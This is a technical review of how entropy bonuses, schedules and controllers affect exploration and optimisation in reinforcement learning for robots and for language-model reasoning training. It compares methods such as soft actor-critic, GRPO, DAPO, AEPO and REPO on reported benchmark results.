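Zhang and colleagues describe these failures as a tradeoff for robustness. An agent that learns to succeed while acting randomly should cope better when something pushes it off course or the environment changes. But they did not test robustness separately, for example by changing the environment after training.

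In a small test of robustness, Yu and colleagues trained agents to cross a square area while avoiding two penalty zones, then added an L-shaped obstacle that the agents had never encountered. Over 500 episodes, soft actor-critic averaged 9.46 and SACLite 9.68. The best possible score without the obstacle is about 10.3. SACLite also performed well when they evaluated it on a reward designed to be unfavourable to it. In these two tests, the agent did not need entropy in its value estimates to be robust. Neither test included an agent trained without any entropy bonus, so they do not measure how much robustness the bonus adds overall.

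### Exploration or easier optimisation

Entropy may help by improving exploration or by making optimisation easier. Both would raise the score, so a learning curve cannot distinguish them. Ahmed and colleagues used the exact gradient in a grid world, so the agent had nothing to discover. Entropy still helped, which shows that easier optimisation is enough to produce a benefit. Exploration may still matter when an agent has to find the reward for itself, as it does in almost every practical task.

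Yu and colleagues' results weaken one version of the exploration argument. Including entropy in the value estimates draws the agent towards states where its policy is still random, which people often take as a sign that it has not learned much there. If this were the main source of exploration, removing entropy from the value estimates should have hurt performance, but SACLite, which removes it, did as well or better on most tasks. The remaining benefit has to come from a random policy in the agent's current state, which could help by making the agent try new actions, by smoothing the objective, or both.

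The task with the wall involves optimisation as well as exploration. The agent has to reach a point directly behind a wall. It earns reward for getting closer and 500 for arriving, and loses 200 for hitting the wall. Soft actor-critic got around the wall, but PPO stopped in front of it, and its σ shrank until it hardly tried other actions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. But in their plots, PPO's advantage estimates were already positive for actions leading to the ends of the wall. PPO still could not reach those actions in small steps, because its normal distribution has a single centre, which would have had to move through actions that hit the wall. More noise might have helped by producing more data about the ends of the wall, or by letting the policy give weight to the actions leading there before its centre moved.

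A cleaner test would train two robot policies on identical stored data, with entropy in the objective of only one, so that any difference between them could not come from what the agent had tried. Zhang and colleagues came close with their two value networks, but they used them to diagnose a single agent and did not train a separate policy from each. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the effect of exploration may be hard to separate from the effect of a smoother objective. They conjecture that methods designed to explore in a more directed way also ultimately work by making the objective smoother.

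Smoothing can also explain why the same randomness helps on one task and hurts on another, even without entropy in the value estimates. Suppose a narrow range of actions, of width 0.2, gives a reward of 1, and a separate range of width 2 gives 0.5. A policy with σ = 1 gets an average reward of only 0.08 when centred on the narrow range and 0.34 when centred on the wide one, so training favours the wide one. With σ = 0.05, the averages are 0.95 and 0.5, so the narrow range is better. Noise flattens narrow peaks, which helps a hopping robot when the peaks are poor solutions that would trap it, but hurts a quadrotor when a narrow peak is the only good solution.

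## Entropy bonuses in language models

A language model faces an extreme version of the quadrotor's problem. At most points in an answer, only a few tokens make sense, and nearly all of the other 150,000 or so would be mistakes. The model chooses a token a thousand times or more before it receives any reward. A robot can often correct a random movement a moment later, but a language model has to continue from a stray token, because each token it chooses becomes part of the next state (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*).

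Some entropy is still useful for learning. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that for a softmax policy with a separate logit for every token in every state, the reward gradient is never larger than twice the sequence entropy. A model whose entropy has collapsed has therefore almost stopped learning, even if its answers are wrong.

### Two distributions with the same entropy

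A policy that chooses among several good tokens can have the same entropy as one that has a small chance of writing nonsense. The table compares two possible next-token distributions over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

| | Two sensible tokens | One sensible token and a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 96% and 4% | 99%, with 1% spread evenly over the vocabulary |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.168 | 0.175 |
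| Effective number of tokens | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Chance that a 1,000-token answer has no stray token | 100% | 0.004% |

A model that used the first distribution at every position would choose the less likely option about 40 times in 1,000 tokens, and each choice would be reasonable. With the second distribution, it would write about ten stray tokens in 1,000, and about one answer of that length in 23,000 would contain none (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004).

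The second distribution has such high entropy because each stray token is extremely unlikely. Its probability is about one in 15 million, so its surprise is 16.5 nats, and the stray tokens together contribute 0.165 of the 0.175 nats. If an agent with four actions spread the same 1% over its three other actions, its entropy would be only 0.067 nats. A language model therefore receives more than twice the entropy bonus for the same rate of mistakes.

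### Pressure on the tail

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that this problem grows with vocabulary size and answer length. The gradient of entropy multiplies the change in each token's probability by 1 + ln π(a), which has a magnitude of 0.3 for a token with probability one half and 12.8 for a token with probability one in a million.

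They define the tail as all tokens with a probability below some threshold δ. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/δ tokens can reach the threshold. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the tail therefore contains at least V − 1/δ of them, and for small δ the sizes of their factors add up to at least

(V − 1/δ) × |1 + ln δ|

For V = 152,064 and δ = 0.001, this is about 890,000 at every position, or about 7 billion over an answer of 8,000 tokens. The real tail is larger than this calculation assumes. In Qwen2.5-7B, Hu and colleagues found that on average fewer than five tokens had a probability above one in a million.

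These totals overstate how much the bonus moves the policy. Hu and colleagues call their sum a diagnostic because it leaves out how strongly each token's probability responds to a change in the model's parameters, and the probabilities of unlikely tokens respond very little. The covariance rule includes this response and gives the push of the bonus on a token's logit as α × π(a) × (−ln π(a) − H). For the second distribution in the table, the pushes on all the stray tokens add up to 0.16α. If those tokens held one millionth of the probability instead of 1%, the pushes would add up to 0.000026α, about 6,000 times less.

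The bonus therefore has little effect on the tail while the tail is nearly empty, and more as the tail gains probability. A network also can't adjust 150,000 logits independently, so one update may flatten the whole distribution. Dividing every logit by 1.01 raises the entropy of the first distribution by 0.004 nats and that of the second, which already produces nonsense, by 0.027. The second distribution gains about seven times as much bonus.

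### A narrow range for the coefficient

Hu and colleagues say that a small entropy coefficient barely increases exploration, while a large one destabilises training. In their run with α = 0.05, entropy rose to its upper limit and the policy became nearly uniform.

A simple example shows why the change can be so sudden. Suppose that one token is right at each position and that choosing any of the other 149,999 lowers the reward by 0.1. The table shows the best policy under the bonus for several values of α.

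| α | Chance of a stray token at each position | Entropy (nats) | Chance that a 1,000-token answer has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0002% | 0.00005 | 99.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.03% | 0.006 | 73% |
| 0.006 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.02% |
| 0.007 | 8.6% | 1.3 | Almost 0 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 10.8 | Almost 0 |

Each wrong token is e^(−0.1/α) times as likely as the right one. This ratio is tiny for every α in the table, but the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, so the wrong ones can have a large total probability. Doubling α from 0.005 to 0.01 changes the policy from nearly deterministic to nearly uniform. For an agent with four actions, the same change raises entropy from almost zero to only 0.0015 nats.

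The reward in real training arrives only at the end, which makes matters worse. Once a mistake has ruined an answer, the model has nothing left to lose by writing the rest at random. Shen's limit on the reward that a bonus can cost reflects this. One part of the limit shrinks as training improves the policy, and the other is

α × (n ln V − ln N)

where n is the length of the answer and N is the number of best possible answers. With α = 0.002 and 1,000 tokens, this is about 24, although a correct answer earns only 1. A billion equally good answers would reduce it by just 0.04. The limit falls below 1 only when α is less than about 0.00008.

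Engineers use much larger coefficients than that without getting gibberish, because training starts from a fluent model and stops long before it reaches the best policy under the bonus. But GRPO can remove this protection. If a rise in entropy makes every answer in a group wrong, all the advantages are zero, and only a penalty for drifting from the reference model, if training includes one, counteracts the bonus.

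### What plain bonuses did in training

Four groups compared GRPO with and without a plain entropy bonus on mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that were correct.

| Study | Model | Test | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | Six benchmarks | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Shen | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Six benchmarks | 61.6 | 62.5 |
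| Cao and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Six benchmarks | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Six benchmarks | 38.7 | 39.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Four benchmarks | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | AIME 2024 | 57.9 | 53.2 |

The bonus helped in five of the six comparisons, but by less than one point in four of them. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) report the largest gain in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. Their plain GRPO run lowered the model's score from 37.8 to 34.9, so the bonus improved on the untrained model by only 3 points. They also saw entropy explode with the bonus. Given 32 attempts per question, the model solved 70% of the AIME 2024 problems with the bonus and 56.7% without it.

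Shen's scores don't reflect some of the instability because they come from each method's best checkpoint, chosen by average test score. With a constant α of 0.002, the entropy was stable at first but fluctuated drastically after about 175 steps. Shen also cites Cui and colleagues' finding that accuracy stayed the same across different coefficients.

Differences of a point or less are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues did not repeat their training runs with different random seeds because of the cost, so they do not estimate how much the scores would vary between runs.

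Strong results are possible without an entropy bonus. In mid-2025, Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with neither a bonus nor a penalty on drift from a reference model, and it scored 63.5 on AIME 2024. Allowing answers of up to about 29,700 tokens instead of 20,500 raised the score to 68.1. They did use the higher upper clipping limit, which also slows the loss of entropy. They argue that this limit mostly affects uncertain positions, while a bonus raises entropy everywhere, including where the model should be certain.

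### Leaving out the tail

If the tail causes the damage, a bonus that excludes it should do better. Hu and colleagues tested this by changing only which tokens counted towards the entropy. On AIME 2024, GRPO scored 57.9 without a bonus, 53.2 with a bonus over the full vocabulary and 58.1 with a bonus over the likely tokens only. Excluding the tail therefore undid the harm, but the restricted bonus beat no bonus by only 0.2 points, which is less than one correct answer in the 240 attempts behind each score.

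Shen's method, AEnt, also leaves out unlikely tokens. At each position, it discards the least likely part of the vocabulary, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy, which Shen calls clamped entropy. AEnt adjusts α automatically to keep the clamped entropy within a set range.

Shen first tried the idea on an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. An ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were, while the clamped version helped in those cases too. In the two language-model comparisons in the table, AEnt averaged 46.8 and 64.4, which is 1.8 and 2.8 points above GRPO. It also needed less computation to match GRPO's best score, 35 GPU-hours instead of 57 in the first comparison and 186 instead of 237 in the second. AEnt kept improving after that, so it used more computation than GRPO to reach its own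 best score.

The reason AEnt works is less clear. It discards a third of the vocabulary in one setting and a quarter in the other. If these fractions count tokens, as the definition suggests, about 100,000 tokens remain and the maximum entropy falls only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats, so the smaller action space can hardly explain the gain. The automatic coefficient doesn't explain it either, since a constant one gave similar scores in Shen's test. With the constant coefficient, however, entropy and answer length grew out of control, and the model repeated reasoning patterns without improving its score.

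Hu and colleagues' method, Info-GRPO, encourages variety among whole answers rather than in the choice of single tokens. Half of the answers to each question come from the usual prompt, and half from a prompt with a random number from 1 to 10 added. The training objective rewards entropy on the usual prompt and penalises it twice as strongly on the numbered ones. The model can then learn a different approach for each number and follow it with little randomness.

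Info-GRPO scored 62.1 on AIME 2024, compared with 57.9 for GRPO, although its token entropy fell faster. Across five benchmarks, it beat GRPO by 2.9 to 4.0 points on three models, but by only 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B. When Hu and colleagues gave the entropy reward the same weight as the penalty, the AIME score dropped to 52.5, below plain GRPO. Adding the numbers without changing the objective also reduced accuracy. Hu and colleagues have not tested keeping the number fixed, so they can't tell how much of the gain comes from varying it.

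### Training only the uncertain tokens

Another approach leaves the objective alone and changes which positions the model learns from. Wang and colleagues first tested whether randomness matters more at some positions than others. In a trained model with 8 billion parameters, they changed the sampling temperature separately for positions above and below an entropy of 0.672, the cutoff for the top 20%. Raising the temperature at the high-entropy positions gave much better results than raising it at the others, where it could make the model write nonsense. Lowering it hurt more at the high-entropy positions.

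They then trained models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses the higher clipping limit and skips questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. In one version, the policy update excluded the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy in each batch. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Change in average answer length (tokens) |
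|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7 | 54.2 | +1,486 |
| 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 | +2,876 |
| 32 billion | 66.6 | 70.7 | +1,378 |

Training only on the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse. For the two larger models, training on the top 10% of tokens was slightly worse than training on the top 20%, and training on all tokens was clearly worse. Training on the top 20% also kept average entropy highest until performance began to level off, although its objective did not reward entropy. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on programming problems, which were not part of its training.

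All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a correct answer also reinforces hundreds of tokens the model would have written anyway. Leaving those tokens out removes updates that could only make the model more certain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smallest model gained little because it lacked the capacity to benefit from more exploration.

Cao and colleagues did not find the same trend with model size. Training only on uncertain tokens raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 34.9 to 43.0 but barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's, which was about 38.8, compared with 38.7 for GRPO. They used different models and limited training answers to 2,048 tokens, a tenth of Wang and colleagues' limit, so the results are not directly comparable.

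In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) object to selecting tokens by Shannon entropy, since very different distributions can have the same entropy. They prefer second-order Rényi entropy, −ln Σ π(a)², in which unlikely tokens count for almost nothing because their probabilities are squared. For the two distributions at the start of this section, it gives 0.080 and 0.020, so the one with two sensible tokens now has four times the entropy of the other.

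The ICT method chooses which tokens to train by comparing the distribution at each position with the average distribution over the whole answer. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or 0.693. Only the 10% of positions that differ most contribute to the update. On models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts was on average 4.4 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 5.0 points higher than with selecting tokens by entropy.

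However, the distribution at a position can differ greatly from the average even when the next token is certain. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to a token whose average probability across the answer is 1%. The divergence is then 0.67, close to the maximum, although only one next token is possible. ICT may therefore also select tokens that are merely unusual, and its gains don't show that every selected position is a decision point.

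### Entropy in the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy to decide how much the model learns from each token. They add a term to the advantage:

new advantage = A + min(w × H, |A| / 2)

where H is the entropy at that position and w is 0.4 for GRPO and 0.1 for PPO. The limit of half the original advantage ensures that a bad answer never receives a positive one.

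Suppose a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. At a position with an entropy of 1 nat, these advantages become 2.13 and −0.29. At a position where the model is certain, they stay the same. The model thus learns more from successful choices at uncertain positions and receives a smaller penalty for unsuccessful ones.

The program treats H as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through it. Unlike an entropy bonus, this method never rewards the model for spreading probability over the vocabulary. It reinforces only tokens that the model wrote, which usually makes the model more confident at those positions and so shrinks the extra term. In training, average entropy settled at 0.17 nats, slightly below the GRPO baseline, while a plain bonus made entropy spike. The table shows the percentage of correct answers per attempt for Qwen2.5-7B.

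| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.7 | 11.9 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with a plain bonus | 9.3 | 16.0 | 54.3 | 57.4 |
| GRPO with entropy in the advantage | 11.8 | 12.6 | 57.8 | 58.5 |

The plain bonus did better on AIME 2024 by 3.4 points, about one problem out of 30, and worse on the other three tests. With 256 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the new method solved 56.7% of the problems, the plain bonus 50.0%, and GRPO 46.7%. The untrained model solved 66.7%, so all three kinds of training made some solutions harder to reach.

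The method lost its advantage over a plain bonus on Cao and colleagues' smallest model, where it averaged 38.2, compared with 40.8 for the plain bonus and 34.9 for GRPO. When Cheng and colleagues used a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.1 with PPO, the average score fell from 51.9 to 47.1.

### Agents that act over many turns

Some language models work as agents that take actions and read the results for 30 turns or more before they learn whether they succeeded. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *EPO* that the main problem in this setting was unstable entropy, which rose and fell sharply while the reward stagnated.

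Xu and colleagues rewarded entropy more in early turns, when the agent should explore, than in later ones. The entropy of early turns hardly changed, because the same network parameters control every turn. The agent also performed worse than when every turn had the same entropy bonus.

The EPO method combines an ordinary entropy bonus with a penalty on tokens whose entropy is below a lower limit or above an upper one. Both limits are multiples of the average entropy over all previous training steps. The penalty's weight is highest at the start of training and then declines.

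The EPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, and a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. The table shows the average success rate after convergence over three random seeds, on task variants the agent had seen in training.

| Task and algorithm | Without EPO | With EPO |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, PPO | 38.4% | 96.8% |
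| ScienceWorld, GRPO | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| ALFWorld, PPO | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| ALFWorld, GRPO | 63.3% | 75.8% |

Results on unseen variants were similar. The very large gain with PPO on ScienceWorld comes mostly from a baseline that had not learned the task well, since GRPO already reached 81.6% without EPO. Xu and colleagues also report one result that EPO made worse. PPO's highest success rate in each ALFWorld run, averaged over seeds, fell from 95.8% to 85.4%.

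On ScienceWorld, the penalty mattered more than the bonus. Success levelled off at 50% to 60% with the bonus alone, compared with 80% to 100% for the full method. It also reached only 50% to 60% with Cheng and colleagues' entropy term in the advantage.

EPO's lower limit conflicts with the idea of training only uncertain tokens. If an agent's text resembles the mathematics answers that Wang and colleagues measured, about half of its tokens have an entropy below 0.01. Most of these would fall below any limit near the historical average, so the penalty would push the model to be less certain about tokens it should be certain about. The agents still learned ScienceWorld, and their average entropy fell from about 1.2 to 0.3 nats during training.

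## Schedules and controllers that set the level of entropy

A fixed entropy coefficient α produces different levels of entropy at different stages of training, because the best policy under the bonus depends on how large α is relative to the differences in value between actions, and those differences change as the agent learns. Early in training, two moves in a video game may differ by only 0.005 in expected reward, because the agent soon loses after either one. With α = 0.01, the best policy then has an entropy of 0.663 nats. Once the agent plays well enough for the choice to matter, the difference might be 0.05, and the same α gives an entropy of 0.040 nats.

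Entropy can also rise under a fixed coefficient. Yan and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO on five difficult tasks, using the coefficient that worked best on each. On two of the tasks, the standard deviation σ of the actions fell at first, then rose, and kept rising after the reward levelled off. They attribute this to the robot collecting the entropy bonus by adding noise to joints that hardly mattered to the task.

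Verma ran into both problems with the search agent, a language model that looks up information over several turns. A small bonus let entropy collapse, a large one made the model write noise, and no constant bonus in between kept entropy steady. Verma argues that the pressure on entropy varies during training, so a bonus that balances it early may be too weak or too strong later.

### Decay schedules and populations of agents

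The simplest response is to plan the change in advance. A cosine schedule, for example, sets the coefficient at step t of T to

α_t = α_0 × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

The entropy coefficient α starts at 0.01 and falls to 0.0085 after a quarter of training, 0.005 halfway, 0.0015 after three quarters and zero at the end. The agent finishes by optimising the reward alone, so the entropy bonus no longer distorts the final policy.

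A schedule's weakness is that it sets α by the training step, regardless of the agent's progress. If a robot learns to stand only after 80% of the planned steps, α has already fallen by 90% when the robot starts learning to walk.

Population-based training runs several agents in parallel with different entropy coefficients. In the usual form of the method, the worst agents periodically copy the networks and coefficients of the best, then multiply the copied coefficient by a random factor such as 0.8 or 1.2. The coefficient can therefore rise or fall over time without a preset schedule. However, a less random policy usually earns more reward in the short term, so frequent comparisons may favour low coefficients before exploration has had time to improve the policy.

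Yan and colleagues tried both approaches on their five tasks. Cosine decay was the best of their hand-designed schedules, and their population of PPO agents adapted its coefficients according to episode reward. The best constant coefficient beat both, but finding it took a separate search for each task. The researchers suggest that frequent changes to α may hurt performance because they keep changing the objective. In Ma's results on HalfCheetah, by contrast, a decaying coefficient beat a constant one, so the benefit of a schedule seems to depend on the task.

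### Soft actor-critic's target entropy

Haarnoja and colleagues gave soft actor-critic a way to adjust α automatically in 2018. The engineer chooses an entropy instead of a coefficient, and the agent solves a constrained problem: maximise the expected reward while keeping the average entropy at or above H_target. The standard method for such problems puts a price on the constraint:

L(π, α) = expected reward + α × (H(π) − H_target), with α ≥ 0

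The policy is adjusted to make L as large as possible, and α to make it as small as possible. For any given α, the term α × H_target is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one for an ordinary bonus with that coefficient. The slope of L with respect to α is H(π) − H_target, and a step downhill gives the update

α ← α − η × (H(π) − H_target)

where η is a learning rate. If entropy is 0.5 nats below the target and η is 0.001, α rises by 0.0005. If entropy is above the target, α falls, and it can fall to zero when the policy would stay random enough without a bonus. Many programs adjust ln α instead, which keeps α positive.

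The advantage is that α adapts to the scale of the rewards. Suppose again that reward drops by k(a − m)²/2 as an action moves away from the best action m, so the best standard deviation is √(α/k). An entropy of −1 nat requires σ = 0.089, and therefore α = 0.0079k. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes k ten times as large, so the update raises α tenfold and the policy stays the same. With a fixed α, σ would shrink to about a third of its value.

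The usual target is minus the number of action components, such as −6 for a robot with six joints. This is a rule of thumb, since the constrained problem accepts any target. Multiplying by the number of components makes sense because the entropies of independent components add, but the choice of −1 nat per component is harder to justify. A uniform distribution has this entropy when its interval has length 0.37, which is 18% of the range if actions run from −1 to 1. If the same actions were rescaled to run from −10 to 10, a target of −1 would correspond to a uniform distribution over only 1.8% of the range.

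The target also applies to the average over states, so a policy can meet a target of −1 by choosing uniformly over the whole range in half of its states and uniformly over 3.4% of the range in the other half. This leaves some room for precise actions at critical moments, but every state still shares one α.

Yan and colleagues object that automatic tuning replaces the difficulty of choosing α with that of choosing the target entropy. A constant target may be too low at the start, when the agent needs to explore, and too high at the end, when it needs precision. In their experiments on a simulated humanoid, soft actor-critic quickly reduced σ early in training and then kept it roughly constant.

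### Choosing a target for a language model

Nothing like −1 nat per component exists for text, so engineers often take the target from the model itself. He and colleagues proposed a threshold rule in 2025 that switches the bonus on only when entropy is below a set value δ:

α_k = c_k if H_k < δ, and 0 otherwise

c_(k+1) = c_k + β if H_k < δ, and c_k − β otherwise

Here k is the training step and β is a small fixed amount. If c starts at 0.002 and β is 0.0005, c grows to 0.007 after ten steps with entropy below the threshold δ. Once entropy reaches δ, the bonus stops, and c shrinks while the bonus is off. Unlike the constraint in soft actor-critic, the rule changes c by the same amount however far entropy is below the threshold.

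*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tests this rule on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with GRPO. The threshold was the model's average entropy on 1,000 training questions before reinforcement learning began. Entropy still dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than with plain GRPO, where entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off early.

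*Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization Breaks The Exploration Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEPO, a method that can hold entropy at a chosen level without an entropy bonus. Besides the usual GRPO answers, the model generates extra answers at a sampling temperature of 1.2 if entropy is below the target and 0.8 if it is above. An added term in the training objective reinforces the correct extra answers and ignores the wrong ones.

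Temperature changes which correct answers get reinforced most. In the earlier example, the model continues with "so" 60% of the time, "thus" 20% of the time and a wrong step otherwise. Both words lead to a correct answer. The table shows the average change in each word's logit from the extra term, in units of the learning rate.

| Sampling temperature | "so" | "thus" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.165 | +0.002 |
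| 1.0 | +0.120 | +0.040 |
| 1.2 | +0.089 | +0.067 |

At the higher temperature, the model writes "thus" more often, so the update strengthens both words almost equally. Entropy still falls in this example because the wrong step loses probability, but about a quarter more slowly than at a temperature of 1. Wang and colleagues also prove only this relative effect, but in their training runs the high-temperature term did raise entropy.

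Unlike a plain entropy bonus, AEPO does not reward the model for spreading probability over the whole vocabulary, because it reinforces a stray token only if the answer is still correct. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four entropy targets and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6 | 32.1 | 11.0 |
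| GRPO with a fixed bonus, α = 0.015 | 51.1 | 31.4 | 10.1 |
| AEPO, target 0.25 nats | 53.0 | 37.9 | 11.3 |
| AEPO, target 0.50 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 12.6 |
| AEPO, target 0.75 | 53.5 | 33.6 | 15.1 |
| AEPO, target 1.00 | 53.1 | 33.2 | 15.6 |

Every target beat GRPO, by 1.4 to 2.3 points. The extra answers alone don't explain the gain, because when Wang and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 1, entropy collapsed and the average was 51.3. The results support preventing this collapse more clearly than they support any particular level of entropy. Wang and colleagues conclude that a moderate level is best, but the four targets differ by less than a point on average, and the lowest target did best on one AIME test while the highest did best on the other.

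The entropy target can also come from other data. Entropy collapses faster when a model trains on very few questions. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied training with only 32 questions from a specialised field, such as physics. They added 384 general common-sense questions and recorded how entropy rose and fell during each answer. A specialised answer earned an extra reward of 1 if its entropy pattern was closer to that of some general answer than to that of any other specialised answer.

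With a 4-billion-parameter model, training on the 32 questions alone gave an average score of 42.6 in physics and 47.4 in code. Adding general questions raised these to 44.1 and 49.5. The full method, which also selected the general questions more carefully, reached 47.0 and 53.4, compared with 44.6 and 51.0 from training on 1,000 specialised questions. In medicine, the full method scored 50.8, below the 56.7 from training on 1,000 questions. One risk is that the extra reward ignores correctness, so a wrong answer with the right entropy pattern earns 1, the same as a correct answer without the pattern.

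### Acting on the advantage or the clipping limit

Petrenko and colleagues built two controllers that both aim for the entropy of the first training iteration. REPO changes the advantage of each token the model wrote:

new advantage = A + α × (−ln π(a|s) − H)

The term in brackets is the token's surprise minus the average surprise, so it raises the advantage of unusual choices and lowers that of common ones. Suppose a diner goes to a familiar restaurant nine times in ten and a new one otherwise. With α = 0.1, the familiar restaurant's advantage falls by 0.022 and the new one's rises by 0.198. Weighted by how often the diner makes each choice, these changes average to zero.

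Petrenko and colleagues prove that this is equivalent on average to an ordinary entropy bonus with the same α. However, REPO needs only the probability of the token the model wrote, which the program already has, while the entropy bonus needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. REPO's gradient is also less noisy when likely tokens tend to have high advantages, as they do while entropy is collapsing.

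One tested variant, REPO-R, sets α to ζ × |A|, where A is the advantage. If ζ is 0.05 and a token's surprise is 5 nats above average, an advantage of 1.73 in a correct answer becomes 2.16, and an advantage of −0.58 in a wrong answer becomes −0.44. The model therefore learns more from unusual tokens in correct answers and less from those in wrong answers. A token in a wrong answer would need a surprise more than 20 nats above average for its penalty to become a reward, so this variant mostly avoids encouraging stray tokens.

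The controller starts ζ at 0.001. At each iteration, it doubles ζ if entropy is below its starting level and halves ζ if entropy is above it. For REPO-R, the absolute value of ζ stays between 0.0001 and 0.05, so ζ reaches its maximum after six doublings from its starting value. If repeated halving would take ζ below the minimum, the controller reverses the sign of ζ and starts to push entropy down.

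ADAPO, the other controller, adjusts PPO's upper clipping limit, which mostly restrains unlikely tokens in good answers. In *Revisiting Entropy*, raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 was enough to turn a fall in entropy into a rise, and more updates per batch made the rise faster. ADAPO starts from 1.28 with the lower limit at 0.8. It then follows

ε ← min(1.05 × ε, 0.32) if entropy is below the starting level

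ε ← max(0.95 × ε, 0.20) if entropy is above it

where the upper limit is 1 + ε. It reaches its highest setting in three iterations and its lowest in seven. This narrow range means that ADAPO can only work if a limit somewhere between 1.2 and 1.32 balances the other pressures on entropy.

Petrenko and colleagues tested the controllers on AIME problems and on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy during training. RLOO, which updates once on each batch and doesn't clip, lost considerably less. DAPO's higher clipping limit preserved more entropy than GRPO's, but in some runs entropy then rose out of control. REPO-R and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO and DAPO, respectively.

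The controllers also left the model better able to learn a new task. Petrenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one of the two tasks, then continued training its best checkpoint on the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with DAPO, and especially REPO-R, still had enough entropy to explore. The results held in both task orders, averaged over three random seeds.

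The best overall result nevertheless came from RLOO, which had no entropy controller. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLOO completed 79% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Petrenko and colleagues see REPO and ADAPO as mainly useful for systems that reuse data or generate answers while the model is still updating, which is faster but lowers entropy.

### The effect of number formats

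A controller can also correct for causes of entropy loss that nobody has noticed. Petrenko and colleagues found one such cause in the rounding of log-probabilities. Language models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant digits. Common training software rounds the log-probabilities to this format before calculating the ratio of a token's new probability to its old probability, which PPO and GRPO clip.

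For a token with a probability of 5%, the log-probability is about −3, and bfloat16 can store it only in steps of 0.016. The rounding errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but the ratio is an exponential, which magnifies positive errors slightly more, so the calculated ratio is too high on average. Tokens therefore reach the upper limit sooner and the lower limit later, and both effects reduce entropy.

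Petrenko and colleagues kept the log-probabilities in full precision and trained in float16, another 16-bit format with three more bits of precision. Using float16 also brought the model's probabilities during text generation closer to those in the training program. With both changes, entropy rose rapidly in a DAPO run on AppWorld, whereas it had collapsed without them under the same algorithm and with the same 8-billion-parameter model.

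The proven bias is too small to explain such a reversal by itself. For the token with a probability of 5%, it raises the ratio by only about 0.002% on average. In the experiment, rounding changed whether clipping applied for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, and Petrenko and colleagues suspect that a very small number of tokens have a large effect. They also suggest that some reported collapses may have been caused by rounding. The reversal happened with DAPO, whose higher upper limit already favours higher entropy, so it does not show that GRPO's 90% loss came from rounding. But it does show that a coefficient or clipping limit copied from another project can have the opposite effect on different software.

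### When low entropy is a good sign

A controller can hold entropy at a target, but it cannot determine whether the target is right. Verma's first search agent seems to be a clear case for intervention. As entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, the answers within each group became alike and earned similar rewards, which left GRPO little to learn from. The agent stopped improving, although the training reward looked normal.

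In later runs with Clip-Cov, by contrast, the agent's scores improved while entropy slowly fell. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one question-answering test and 5.6 on another. This is weak evidence because Verma's validation tests at that stage had about 36 questions each, so the gains amount to three and two more correct answers.

A stronger case is a 30-billion-parameter model that Verma trained on mathematics. Its entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 nats, about as low as at the end of the failed search run, but its accuracy on held-out problems was still rising. Verma first classed this entropy loss as wasted but later changed that judgment. A rule that stopped training whenever entropy fell below a set level would have ended one of the best runs.

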